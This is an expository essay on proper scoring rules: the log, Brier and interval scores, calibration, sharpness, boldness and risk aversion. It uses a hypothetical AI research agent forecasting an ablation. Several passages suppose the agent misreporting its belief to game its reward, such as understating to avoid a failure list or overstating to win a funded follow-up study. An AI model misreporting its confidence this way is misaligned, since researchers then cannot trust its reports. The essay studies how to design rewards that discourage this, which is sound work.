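# Rewarding bold and informative predictions with proper scoring rules

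## Why an agent hedges, and what a score has to reward

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed the most widely used one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for grading forecasts of rain. A score can describe how good a forecaster is, or it can serve as a reward. The choice of formula matters much more when the score is a reward, because the forecaster will adapt to it. Someone who loses money or standing with every wrong prediction can protect themselves by predicting very little. Much of the theory of scoring rules concerns how to discourage this without encouraging the forecaster to bluff.

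Suppose an AI agent working as a research assistant has to explain why a language model often agrees with users who state falsehoods. The model did so on 4% of a set of test prompts before fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of texts, here customer-service transcripts) and does so on 60% now. The agent traces the change to one small component of the network. The researchers plan an ablation, in which they will disable that component and run the prompts again. The effect should disappear if the agent's explanation is right, and the agent believes there is an 80% chance that it will. The researchers start from 20%, since about one in five of their earlier ablations abolished the effect under study.

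The agent could now write that "the component may play some role in this behaviour." If the effect vanishes, or the rate falls from 60% to 45%, the component played some role. If nothing changes, the prediction only said "may", or perhaps a second component took over the job. No result counts against the sentence, and the agent could have written it with a belief of 80%, with a belief of 20%, or without having looked at the model at all. A researcher who reads it therefore has no reason to move from 20% and still can't tell whether the experiment is worth an afternoon.

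### Four ways to hedge

An agent hedges, in the sense that matters for rewards, when it gives a vaguer or safer prediction than what it knows, or could easily find out, would support. This definition covers four habits that look alike to an observer but need different fixes.

Popper (1962), in *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, describes vague wording as a soothsayer's trick: to "predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail". One of his examples is the Viennese psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime. A man who gives his life trying to save the child also feels inferior, and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers thought this perfect fit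 was the theory's great strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness. A scoring rule can't correct for this kind of vagueness, because there is no probability to score and no event to score it against. The question has to be worded precisely before anyone makes a forecast.

An agent that does state a probability may still report a lower one than it believes. Suppose a reviewer keeps a list of the agent's embarrassing failures, meaning failed predictions that it had put at 70% or higher. If the agent believes 80% and reports 80%, it has a one-in-five chance of landing on the list. If it reports 69%, it has no chance of landing there, so it reports 69%. Brier described the same problem in weather forecasting. Forecasters could ignore the grading system or choose their forecasts to suit it, and he observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score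 than to work out the weather. An agent whose training depends on its score is always in that position. To remove the incentive to understate, the scoring rule has to give the honest report the highest expected reward.

However, an agent can report honestly without making much effort to learn. Say it could spend ten minutes checking how active the component is on a few dozen prompts. The check has a 75% chance of raising its belief to 95% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 35%. (The weighted average is the 80% it started from, as coherence requires.) If the agent skips the check and reports 80%, its report matches its belief, but the researchers get less information than they could have. Whether it does the check depends on how much it expects its score to improve and how much it minds spending the ten minutes. So even a scoring rule that rewards honesty won't remove avoidable ignorance if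 the rewards are too small.

An agent can also hedge by choosing safe questions. If it picks its own predictions, it might predict with 99% confidence that disabling the model's entire final layer will turn the output into gibberish. The prediction is clear, the 99% is the agent's honest estimate, and more work would barely improve it, but everybody already knew it. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that the standard scores use only the forecasts a person reports and don't account for which questions that person chose to answer. To counter this, either somebody else must set the questions or the agent's predictions must be compared with what anyone would have predicted.

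### Honest, calibrated, sharp and bold

For scoring, a forecast is a set of probabilities over everything that could happen, such as 80% that the ablation abolishes the effect and 20% that it does not. The outcome is whichever of these happens. The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert distinguish two meanings of "hedging". In ordinary speech, a forecaster hedges by avoiding a definite commitment and spreading the probability over several outcomes, so a forecast of 80% is a hedge. Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein, writing in 1967, instead called it hedging whenever a forecaster's forecast differs from their judgment. By their definition, an agent that believes 80% and reports 80% is not hedging, but an agent that must answer yes or no, and answers yes, almost always is, because it has to claim a certainty it lacks. Their definition is clearly better for designing rewards, because requiring yes-or-no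 answers would hide the difference between 80% and 99%, which is often exactly what the researchers need to know.

A scoring rule is proper if an agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. The reviewer's list of embarrassments is improper, since an agent that believes 80% expects a higher reward for reporting 69%. The log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and the Brier score (the squared distance between report and outcome, negated when used as a reward) are both strictly proper. J. Frank Yates points out that propriety matters when the score rewards the forecaster, but someone who only wants to assess a finished collection of forecasts can do without it.

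An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that four in five of the results it puts at 80% occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained on only half of the occasions when forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, so they were overconfident at the top of their scale. But an agent can easily be calibrated without being useful. If one in five ablations in a laboratory succeeds, an agent that reports 20% for every ablation is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between experiments. Brier noted that one must also know how often a forecaster uses each part of the scale, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those at the extremes.

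This second quality, sharpness, is how far a forecast concentrates probability on a few outcomes. A split of 95 to 5 is sharper than a split of 60 to 40, regardless of what anyone else expected. Boldness is the distance between a forecast and the baseline, which is the forecast used for comparison, such as a base rate, a simpler model's forecast or a market price. The agent's 80% is bold because the baseline is 20%. Its 99% for gibberish after the final layer is removed is very sharp but not bold at all, since any reasonable baseline also gives about 99%. A forecast can also be bold with no sharpness, as when the agent gives 50% to a result that the baseline puts at 3%.

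These judgments depend on a sensible baseline. Meteorologists usually take the climatological frequency, and Brier remarked that his score gives a forecaster credit for recognising a departure from normal conditions. Jolliffe and Stephenson describe how to turn the Brier score into a "skill score" by comparing it with the score of an unskilful reference forecast, and they treat the choice of reference as an open question. The choice matters because the remark about the final layer would count as bold against a coin-flip baseline of 50%. Sharpness and boldness are both fixed before the outcome occurs, so an agent can increase either by simply stating a more extreme probability. The researchers therefore shouldn't reward either one unless the reward also depends on the outcome.

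### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be scored only if its question has a definite answer. Rogers (2022) gives an invented example in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, which proposes a public database of scientific predictions. A climate scientist asks whether one research group's model will estimate the number of large storms in the United States in the 2020s more accurately than a rival's. Neither group can safely bet on that, because nobody has defined "large storm" or "more accurate". After some negotiation, the question becomes whether Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024, a number that one model allows and the other excludes. The groups may still have to agree on how to measure, which published sources count, and how to treat statistical uncertainty.

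A scorable prediction therefore needs a fixed set of outcomes, a procedure for deciding between them and a date. Brier required the outcomes to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them occurs. For the ablation, the researchers might define "abolished" as agreement with fewer than 10% of the false statements on the same prompts, count every other result as "not abolished", and commit to running the test by Friday. They should also require that the model still answer ordinary questions correctly, and count a failure as "not abolished". Otherwise, an ablation that wrecks the model would drop its agreement rate to zero, and the agent's prediction would come true for a reason unrelated to the agent's explanation.

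The agreement has to come before the result. Popper likewise demanded that psychoanalysts say, before looking, which observable situations would refute their theory. Rogers observes that in technical fields the people competent to judge an outcome are often the forecaster's competitors, which discourages participation. An ablation is easier to judge because a script can do the counting. However, a precise criterion can be a poor measure of the broader claim. The tornado count in one state in one year is only weak evidence of which model is better over a decade, so a group could lose the bet even if its model is the better one. An agent could likewise lose if its explanation is broadly correct but its ablation leaves the rate at 11%.

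### Content against probability

The idea that science should value risky claims is mostly Popper's. What impressed him about Einstein's theory of gravitation was that it implied a shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, which astronomers could check during the eclipse of 1919, and that the absence of the shift would have refuted it. A confirmation should count, he concluded, only if without the theory we should have expected an event incompatible with it. In present terms, the theory has to beat a baseline. Popper even offered a measure of the explanatory power of a theory *t* with respect to evidence *e*:

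(P(*e* given *t*) − P(*e*)) / (P(*e* given *t*) + P(*e*))

If the agent's explanation gives abolition a probability of 80%, and we use the baseline's 20% as P(*e*), the value is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. The value is zero for the gibberish prediction, where both probabilities are 99%.

Popper concluded from this that the more content a statement has, the less probable it is. Suppose an agent gives "The ablation abolishes the effect" a probability of 80%. It cannot consistently give "The ablation abolishes the effect and leaves the model's other answers unchanged" a higher probability, and might give it 50%. "The component may play some role" has a probability of practically 100%, because it excludes nothing. An agent that gets a fixed reward for each true statement will end up making statements like this last one. Popper argued that scientists accordingly look for powerful, improbable theories that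 then survive severe tests, rather than for highly probable ones.

The agent's prediction is improbable under the baseline but quite probable to the agent, and this gap makes it valuable. This resolves part of the conflict, but the rest remains because adding content to a prediction lowers its probability from every point of view, including that of the best-informed agent.

The philosopher Isaac Levi tried to put a rate of exchange on it. His *Gambling with Truth* (1967) began what Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes as a decision-theoretic reconstruction of epistemology, in which an inquirer weighs the avoidance of error against the value of information. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the rule. To each claim A the inquirer assigns the value

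Q(A) − b·M(A)

where Q(A) is the inquirer's probability for A, and M(A) is a second probability that measures how little A rules out. The number b, between 0 and 1, is what Levi called the degree of boldness. (It is an appetite for content, and should not be confused with distance from a baseline.) Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red, white or blue. The inquirer gives red 90% and white 9%, and each colour has an M of one third. With b at 0.3, "red" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 and "red or white" 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the inquirer says "red". With b at 0.2 the values are about 0.83 and 0.86, and the more cautious inquirer says "red or white". The switch comes at 0.27, and below 0.03 the inquirer says nothing at all.

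Levi's M does not come from anybody's forecast, but we can replace it with the baseline. Predicting abolition is then worth 0.8 − 0.2b to the agent and silence is worth 1 − b, so the agent makes the prediction whenever b exceeds 0.25. The gibberish prediction is worth 0.99 − 0.99b, which is less than silence is worth for every b below 1, so the agent stays silent. That seems right, since the prediction merely repeats the baseline.

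Levi thought that saying less is sometimes justified, and that anyone who insists on a definite conclusion must argue that suspending judgment between some of the answers would serve the inquiry worse. Olsson agrees but adds that "red or white" still doesn't answer what colour the liquid is, so the inquirer has every reason to keep looking. A more practical weakness of using the rule to reward an agent is that the agent only asserts an answer, without stating its confidence. With b at 0.5, the agent predicts abolition whenever its belief is above 60%, so the researchers cannot tell an agent at 61% from one at 99%.

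Popper's scheme has a related gap, because the effect's survival does not refute a forecast of 80%. He admitted that he had not been fully satisfied with his early account of how to refute statistical statements.

Forecasting research approached the problem differently, by having the forecaster state a probability and then grading it. Brier did this for rain in 1950. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992, reprinted from 1952) likewise suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates, and mentioned a connection with information theory. Neither method required deciding which claims are worth making, because the weather service chooses the question and the forecaster only supplies the probability. An agent that explains research results usually chooses both. If it is graded with a strictly proper score and can choose between the two claims about the ablation, it will honestly report 80%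 on the weaker claim or 50% on the stronger one, but it expects a better score from the weaker claim.

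## How the log and Brier scores pay for sharp forecasts

Suppose for now that the researchers choose the question, so the agent only has to decide which probability p to state for "the ablation abolishes the effect". Let x be 1 if the effect disappears and 0 if it survives. The two standard scores are:

- Log score: log₂ p if x = 1, and log₂(1 − p) if x = 0.
- Brier score, as a reward: −(p − x)².

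An agent that reports 100% and is right gets zero under both rules, which is the best possible score. Researchers who want to avoid negative scores can add the same amount to every score without changing any incentive. Conventions differ between papers. Brier summed the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes/no question. Most recent work treats scores as penalties, so lower is better, although Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) remark in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such penalties should really be called loss functions.

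### Why the honest report earns most

Say the agent believes that the effect will disappear with probability q. If it reports p, its expected log score is

q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

and the derivative of this with respect to p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p) ln 2). The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The expected reward therefore rises while p is below q and falls once p is above q, so it peaks at p = q and nowhere else. This is strict propriety. For the Brier score the expected reward is

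−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

with derivative 2(q − p), and the same argument applies.

Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the agent's reward is the probability it gave to what happened, so p if the effect disappears and 1 − p if it survives. The expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on p. An agent that believes 80% therefore increases its expected reward every time it raises its report, so it ends up reporting 100%.

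Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this "linear score" can mislead badly. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts from five runs of a weather model, and turned each set of runs into a bell curve of adjustable width. The actual errors were about one and a half times as large as the spread of the five runs, so a sensible curve had to be wider than that spread. The log score was best when the curve's width was 2.41 times the spread, while the linear score was best at 0.05 times, a width that implies almost no uncertainty about the pressure.

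### Hedging and overclaiming at a belief of 80%

The table compares the agent's honest report with a hedge at 50% and an overclaim at 99%.

| Report | Log score if effect disappears | Log score if it survives | Expected log score | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 | −0.16 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 | −0.196 |

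Honest reporting gives the best expected score under both rules, but they rank the two mistakes differently. The log score penalizes the overclaim of 99% more than the hedge of 50%, while the Brier score does the reverse. Under the Brier score, an agent that believes q and reports p loses exactly (p − q)² in expectation compared with reporting q, so the hedge loses more because 50% is farther from 80% than 99% is. Under the log score, the expected loss is q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as p approaches certainty.

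The log score doesn't always favour hedging over overclaiming. An agent that believes 80% and reports 95% still expects slightly more than the −1.00 it would get by reporting 50%, and overclaiming becomes worse than reporting 50% only above about 96.4%. Under Brier, even a report of 100% has a better expected score than a report of 50% for this agent, and for any agent whose belief is above 75%. Researchers have a reason to use the log score if they mostly fear bluffing, and some reason to use Brier if they mostly fear vagueness. An agent that knows its own belief and cares only about its expected score will report that belief under either rule.

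### Why knowledge earns more than ignorance

So far the scores only make the agent report what it believes. They also pay more, on average, for a better-informed belief. Setting p = q gives the expected reward of an honest agent:

- Log score: q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is Shannon's entropy with a minus sign.
- Brier score: −q(1 − q).

An honest agent's expected log and Brier scores are lowest at a belief of 50%, where they equal −1 and −0.25 respectively, and rise to zero as the belief approaches 0% or 100%. Both curves are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If the report is fixed at, say, 80% while the belief varies, the expected score follows a straight line, because the two possible scores stay the same and only their probabilities change. Each possible report has its own line. An honest agent always gets the highest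 of these lines at its belief, so its curve is the upper edge of all the lines, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex.

Convexity makes information valuable. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and can learn something that will move it to 80% or 20%, with equal chances. Its expected log score is −1.00 bits if it learns nothing and −0.72 bits if it learns, whichever way it moves. The corresponding Brier scores are −0.25 and −0.16. A particular discovery can still lower the agent's expected score. For example, evidence that takes it from 80% down to 35% lowers its expected log score from −0.72 to −0.93 bits. But averaged over everything the agent might learn, its expected score can't be lower than it was before, though the gain may not justify the effort of looking.

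Gneiting and Raftery prove that the connection holds in both directions. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a score for a yes/no question is strictly proper exactly when its payments come from a strictly convex curve G by the recipe

- payment if it happens: G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)
- payment if it doesn't: G(p) − pG′(p)

where G′ is the slope. With G(p) = −p(1 − p) the slope is 2p − 1, and the recipe returns −(1 − p)² and −p², which is the Brier score. Researchers can therefore design a score by drawing the curve of what they want to pay for each state of knowledge. The curve need not have its lowest point at 50%. The log and Brier curves do because both scores treat "yes" and "no" symmetrically.

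### Murphy's split of the Brier score

An agent that makes many predictions gets an average score, and a single average doesn't reveal whether the agent was badly calibrated or merely uninformed. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability, and note how often the event occurred in each group. Then

average Brier reward = resolution − reliability − uncertainty

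Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in its group. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, so it is large when the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty, which depends only on the questions, is the base rate times one minus the base rate.

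Suppose the agent makes predictions about 100 ablations, of which 20 succeed. It gives 20 of the ablations an 80% chance of success, and 14 of these succeed. It gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and 6 of those succeed. The observed frequencies are therefore 70% and 7.5%. The table compares this agent with three others. One always reports the base rate. The other two sort the ablations into the same two groups as this agent, but one states the correct frequencies and the other exaggerates.

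| Reports | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average Brier reward | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.160 | −0.72 |
| 70% and 7.5% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | −0.098 | −0.48 |
| 80% and 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | −0.100 | −0.50 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.0202 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | −0.118 | −0.81 |

The exaggerator has by far the sharpest forecasts, but it separates the ablations no better than the others do, so it gets no extra resolution, only a larger deduction for reliability. Gneiting and Raftery state the general aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and the table shows how the Brier score serves that aim. For a calibrated forecaster, resolution is the variance of its reports, so sharper reports earn more. Once the reports are sharper than the evidence supports, additional sharpness reduces the payment.

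The last column shows why the researchers should choose a score before they start paying. Under the Brier score, the exaggerator easily beats the forecaster who always says 20%, but under the log score it loses to that forecaster because 12 of its 100 predictions were wrong at 99% confidence. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data one collects, and that the only remedy is to choose the score with the application in mind. They also give a version of Murphy's split that works for any proper score.

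The split needs a fair number of forecasts in each group. If an agent correctly gives each of five independent ablations an 80% chance of success, exactly four will succeed only about 41% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent will look miscalibrated by chance.

### Unlimited losses

Under the log score, an agent that reports 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considers this a serious defect for an app for practising forecasting. Beginners make terrible predictions and need to be able to recover from them, but one or two can dominate their average score. Greenberg also speculates that a few enormous penalties make people afraid to state high confidence, which would lead them to hedge even though the score is meant to discourage hedging.

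Greenberg's remedy is to cap the reports, often called clipping. If the agent can't report above 99% or below 1%, it never loses more than 6.64 bits. An agent that believes 99.9% will report 99%, since its expected reward rises up to the cap. Clipping loses some information at the extremes, and the score is no longer strictly proper there, but the agent has no reason to distort a belief within the permitted range.

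Capping the log score's loss means that honest reports no longer always maximize an agent's expected score. Suppose the most an agent can lose on one prediction is 5 bits. An agent with a belief of 95% expects −0.29 from an honest report. If it reports 100%, it gets zero with probability 95% and loses 5 bits with probability 5%, for an expected −0.25. Every agent whose belief lies between about 92% and certainty does better by claiming certainty. The Brier score doesn't need a cap, because its worst possible reward is −1.

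### Rare events

The Brier score has its own weakness when probabilities are very small. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, compare the two scores for an event with a true probability of 0.001. They chose this figure because it resembles the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Because the Brier score depends on absolute differences, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.002. A forecaster who misses the danger entirely by calling the event impossible therefore expects a better score than one who says 0.003, which is off by a factor of three. The log score depends on ratios, so a forecast of zero has an expected score of minus infinity.

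The two scores also differ in how they weight the decisions people base on a forecast. Suppose many people use the forecast, and each takes precautions if the stated probability exceeds a personal threshold. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Schervish, describe proper scores as weighted averages over these thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

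This matters for an agent that screens thousands of components, of which perhaps one in a thousand has any effect. Under Brier, it gives up only a millionth of a point per component by reporting zero for all of them. Serafini and colleagues would choose the log score where overconfidence can endanger lives, and think Brier may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

With either score, though, comparing forecasts of rare events takes many predictions. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 yes/no predictions and two competing forecasts, one that is always 0.001 and one that is always a third of that. To favour the higher forecast with statistical confidence, they need more than 12 events, and to favour the lower one, fewer than 2. If 0.001 is correct, the expected number of events is 10, and more than 12 will occur only about one time in five. The researchers would therefore usually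 be unable to favour either forecast after 10,000 predictions.

### More than two outcomes, and more than one prediction

Suppose the researchers distinguish three results: the effect disappears, it shrinks, or nothing changes. One agent gives these 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 60%, 40% and 0%. If the effect disappears, both get −0.74 under the log score, because only the probability of the actual result counts. Under the Brier score, summed over all three results, the first gets −0.24 and the second −0.32, because the second put its remaining 40% on one wrong result instead of splitting it between two.

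With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth, strictly proper score based solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurs, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't depend on the report. Suppose an agent receives s(p) when an outcome it gave probability p occurs. Its best report is its true belief, and since its reported probabilities must sum to 1, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain from there. This requires q·s′(q) to be the same for every outcome, where q is the probability the agent believes that outcome has. For this to hold for all beliefs, s′(p) must be a constant divided by p, so s is a logarithm.

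Whether the property is desirable is a matter of dispute. The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability a scientist gives to the truth should count when we judge their conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have disagreed, since a forecaster who expected 19 degrees on a day that reached 20 seems to deserve some credit. (The Brier score doesn't give that credit either when the outcomes are separate categories, because it has no notion of which categories are close together.)

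The log score's second property is more clearly useful for research agents. The scores for the parts of a prediction add up to the score for the whole. Suppose the agent gives 80% to the effect disappearing, and 62.5% to the model's other answers staying unchanged if it does. Together these imply a 50% chance that both happen. If both happen, the agent gets log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 for the first prediction and log₂ 0.625 = −0.68 for the second. The total is −1.00, which equals log₂ 0.5. So the agent gets the same total whether the researchers score the two results separately or jointly, and it can't raise that total by splitting or combining predictions. Under the Brier score, the two separate predictions earn −0.18 in total, while the single yes/no prediction that both happen earns −0.25.

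Separate predictions earn the same total score as a joint forecast if each later prediction takes the earlier results as given and the joint forecast covers every combination of results. Greenberg notes that for independent events the plain probabilities are enough. If the effect disappears but the other answers change, the separate predictions earn −1.74, and so does a joint forecast that gave this combination 30%. An agent asked only whether "both happen" would get −1.00.

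### Predicting a number

Many research questions ask for a quantity. The researchers might want to know how far the ablation will change the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, in percentage points. Here the agent can state an interval that should contain the result with, say, 90% probability. If the researchers paid only for intervals that contain the result, the agent would answer "between −100 and +100". Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u, a result x and a permitted error rate α (here 0.1), the reward is

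−(u − l) − (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

With α at 0.1, each point of interval width lowers the reward by 1, and each point by which the result falls outside the interval lowers it by 20. An agent that predicts a change in accuracy between −4 and 0 points receives a reward of −4 if accuracy falls by 1 point. If accuracy falls by 5 points, the result lies one point outside the interval and the reward is −24.

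The factor 2/α makes the honest interval the best one. Raising the upper end by a small step always lowers the agent's reward by the size of that step, but it also adds back 20 times as much when the result lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the result has a 5% chance of lying above the interval. Likewise, the best lower end leaves a 5% chance of the result lying below it. For an agent whose belief is a bell curve around −2 with 90% of its mass between −4 and 0, the interval from −4 to 0 has an expected reward of −5.0. The expected reward is −7.6 for a bluff of −3 to −1 and −8.0 for a hedge of −6 to 2.

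Gneiting and Raftery tested the interval score on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series that is sometimes calm and sometimes volatile. They compared three methods of making 95% intervals, all of which contained the result about 95% of the time. The first method matched the interval to the true uncertainty at each step, and its average width was 4.00. The second used the same interval throughout and averaged 5.45. The third was designed to minimize average width, and it averaged 3.79 because its interval shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. The first method had the best interval score, at −9.55, compared with −10.64 for the third and −16.09 for the second, although the third would have been chosen on coverage and average width alone.

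Greenberg lists several drawbacks. A bad miss can lose an enormous number of points, an agent that admits its ignorance with a very wide interval is penalized heavily, and a result at the edge of the interval scores the same as one in the middle. The reward also depends on the units, so a prediction about accuracy in percentage points carries a hundred times the weight of the same prediction written as a fraction. For positive quantities, taking logarithms of the endpoints and the result removes this dependence, but this doesn't work for a change in accuracy, which can be negative. If the agent can state a whole distribution, the researchers can use the continuous ranked probability score instead. It applies the Brier score to the question "will the result be below this value?" for every possible value and adds up the scores, so it gives credit for near misses.

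### When the honest report stops paying

All the proofs above assume that the agent wants the highest expected reward and that nothing else depends on its report. Risk aversion violates the first assumption. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 × (1 − (p − x)²). If she reports 75%, she gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. If she reports 50%, she gets 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that to the higher but uncertain reward.

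For some forms of risk aversion one can work out the size of the distortion. Liu and Saona study agents for whom an amount of money z has the utility −e^(−θz), where θ measures how much they dislike risk. If such an agent receives a log score in natural logarithms, setting the derivative to zero gives

reported odds = (believed odds)^(1/(1 + θ))

An agent with θ = 1 that believes an event has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) reports 67% (odds of 2 to 1). Researchers who knew θ could recover the agent's belief by squaring the reported odds, or they could set the payments so that the agent's utility, rather than the amount paid, follows a proper score.

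Usually they won't know θ, least of all for an AI system, so a payment rule that works for every θ would be convenient. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from special cases at reports of exactly 0% and 100%, such a rule must either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher amount if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. Like Levi's rule, the second kind doesn't reveal how confident the agent is.

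Paying in lottery tickets removes a risk-averse agent's reason to hedge, an approach Liu and Saona trace to work by Nicolas Lambert. The agent wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (p − x)². It can only win or not win, so it wants the best chance of winning, however much it dislikes risk. If it believes the event is 80% likely, it wins 84% of the time by reporting 80%, 75% by hedging at 50%, and about 80% by overclaiming at 99%.

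Other stakes are harder to deal with. A bonus that depends only on the result doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's report, since no report can change the bonus, but it distorts a risk-averse agent's report because that agent can use the score as insurance. The agent with θ = 1 would lower its report to 50% if it would gain another 1.39 units whenever the effect disappeared.

Even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to misreport if it cares how people react to its report. Suppose the agent wants a follow-up study that the researchers will fund only if it reports at least 90%. If it believes the probability is 80%, reporting 90% lowers its expected reward by 0.01 under the Brier score, or by 0.064 bits under the log score, and it will exaggerate if the study is worth more to it than that. The researchers can increase this loss by multiplying every payment by a hundred, but they need some idea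 of what the study is worth to the agent to know whether that is enough.

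## Why extra payments for boldness produce exaggeration

A strictly proper score already pays more for a sharp forecast than for a vague one, as long as the evidence supports it. Researchers who still find their agent too cautious may want to add something for boldness. Suppose they take the Brier reward and add a bonus that grows with the report's distance from 50%:

−(p − x)² + λ(p − ½)²

Here λ sets the size of the bonus. For an agent with belief q, the expected reward changes with p at the rate 2(q − p) + 2λ(p − ½). If λ is below 1, this reaches zero at

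p = ½ + (q − ½)/(1 − λ)

so the agent stretches its distance from 50% by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.25, an agent that believes 80% reports 90%. Any agent with a belief above 87.5% reports 100%, because the formula would take it past the end of the scale, and any agent below 12.5% reports zero.

Even a small bonus has this effect, because the expected Brier reward is almost flat around the honest report. Moving from an honest 80% to 81% lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.0001 but adds 0.0015 in bonus. The log score is just as flat there, so the same bonus would distort it too. At λ = 1 the terms in p² cancel, leaving the linear score minus a constant, which pushes reports all the way to 0% or 100%.

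Researchers who know λ can partly correct for the exaggeration by reading a report of 90% as a belief of 80%. But they can't distinguish a belief of 88% from one of 99.9%, because agents with either belief report 100%. Researchers could also get the same incentive as the bonus, while keeping honest reports optimal, by multiplying the plain Brier score by a constant. With λ at 0.25, an agent's expected reward rises by 0.12 when its belief moves from 50% to 80%, compared with 0.09 under the plain Brier score. Multiplying the plain Brier score by 4/3 also gives 0.12.

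In the running example, a bonus for distance from the baseline is worse than one for distance from ½. If λ(p − 0.2)² replaces λ(p − ½)², the best report is 0.2 + (q − 0.2)/(1 − λ), so an agent that believes 80% reports 100%. An agent that agrees with the baseline still reports 20%. The bonus therefore distorts only forecasts that differ from the baseline, which are the ones the researchers wanted more of.

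### Multiplying correctness by surprise

An added bonus goes to the agent even when its forecast fails. It seems natural to make the bonus conditional on being right, by multiplying a measure of correctness by a measure of surprise. Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, use such a formula to rank language models by how creatively they fill the gaps in a story. Each answer earns

satisfy × (1 + surprise)

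where "satisfy" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets the plot's requirements, in the opinion of three language models, two of which are also contestants. "Surprise" is the answer's distance in meaning from the average answer of the twelve models in the comparison. A strange answer that breaks the plot earns nothing, and a correct but ordinary one keeps its basic score.

The formula also rewards exaggeration in the ablation forecast, with 1 − (p − x)² as correctness and the distance from the baseline's 20% as surprise. An agent that believes 80% expects a score of 0.84 × 1.6 = 1.34 if it reports 80%. If it reports 100%, its expected correctness drops to 0.80 but its surprise factor rises to 1.8, for an expected score of 1.44.

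The formula doesn't cause this problem in its original use, because a story completion isn't a statement of belief. The judges see the whole answer, and there is no private probability for the model to misreport. Researchers can't use the formula to reward reported probabilities, but they could use it for similar purposes, such as sorting confirmed findings by how unexpected they were or deciding which of several hypotheses to read first.

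It's still a rough ranking tool. Zou and Xu tested it on one Chinese mystery story with 36 gaps. It separated GPT-3.5-turbo (6.44 points out of 14) from the newer models, which scored between 7.46 and 8.69. But the three judges agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A coarser marking scale didn't help. Surprise also depends on which models are compared, so adding one changes every model's score.

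### Payment at baseline odds

Another way to reward correct surprises is to pay as a bookmaker does. The agent names one outcome and, if it is right, receives 1 divided by that outcome's baseline probability. If the baseline probability of "abolished" is 20%, a correct "abolished" earns 5 and a correct "not abolished" earns 1.25.

An agent that has looked at the component without finding much might put the chance that ablation will abolish the effect at 30%. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for predicting abolition and 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875 for predicting survival. It therefore predicts abolition, although it thinks the effect will probably survive. Predicting abolition has the higher expected reward whenever the agent puts the chance of abolition above 20%, so an agent at 21% and an agent at 99% make the same prediction.

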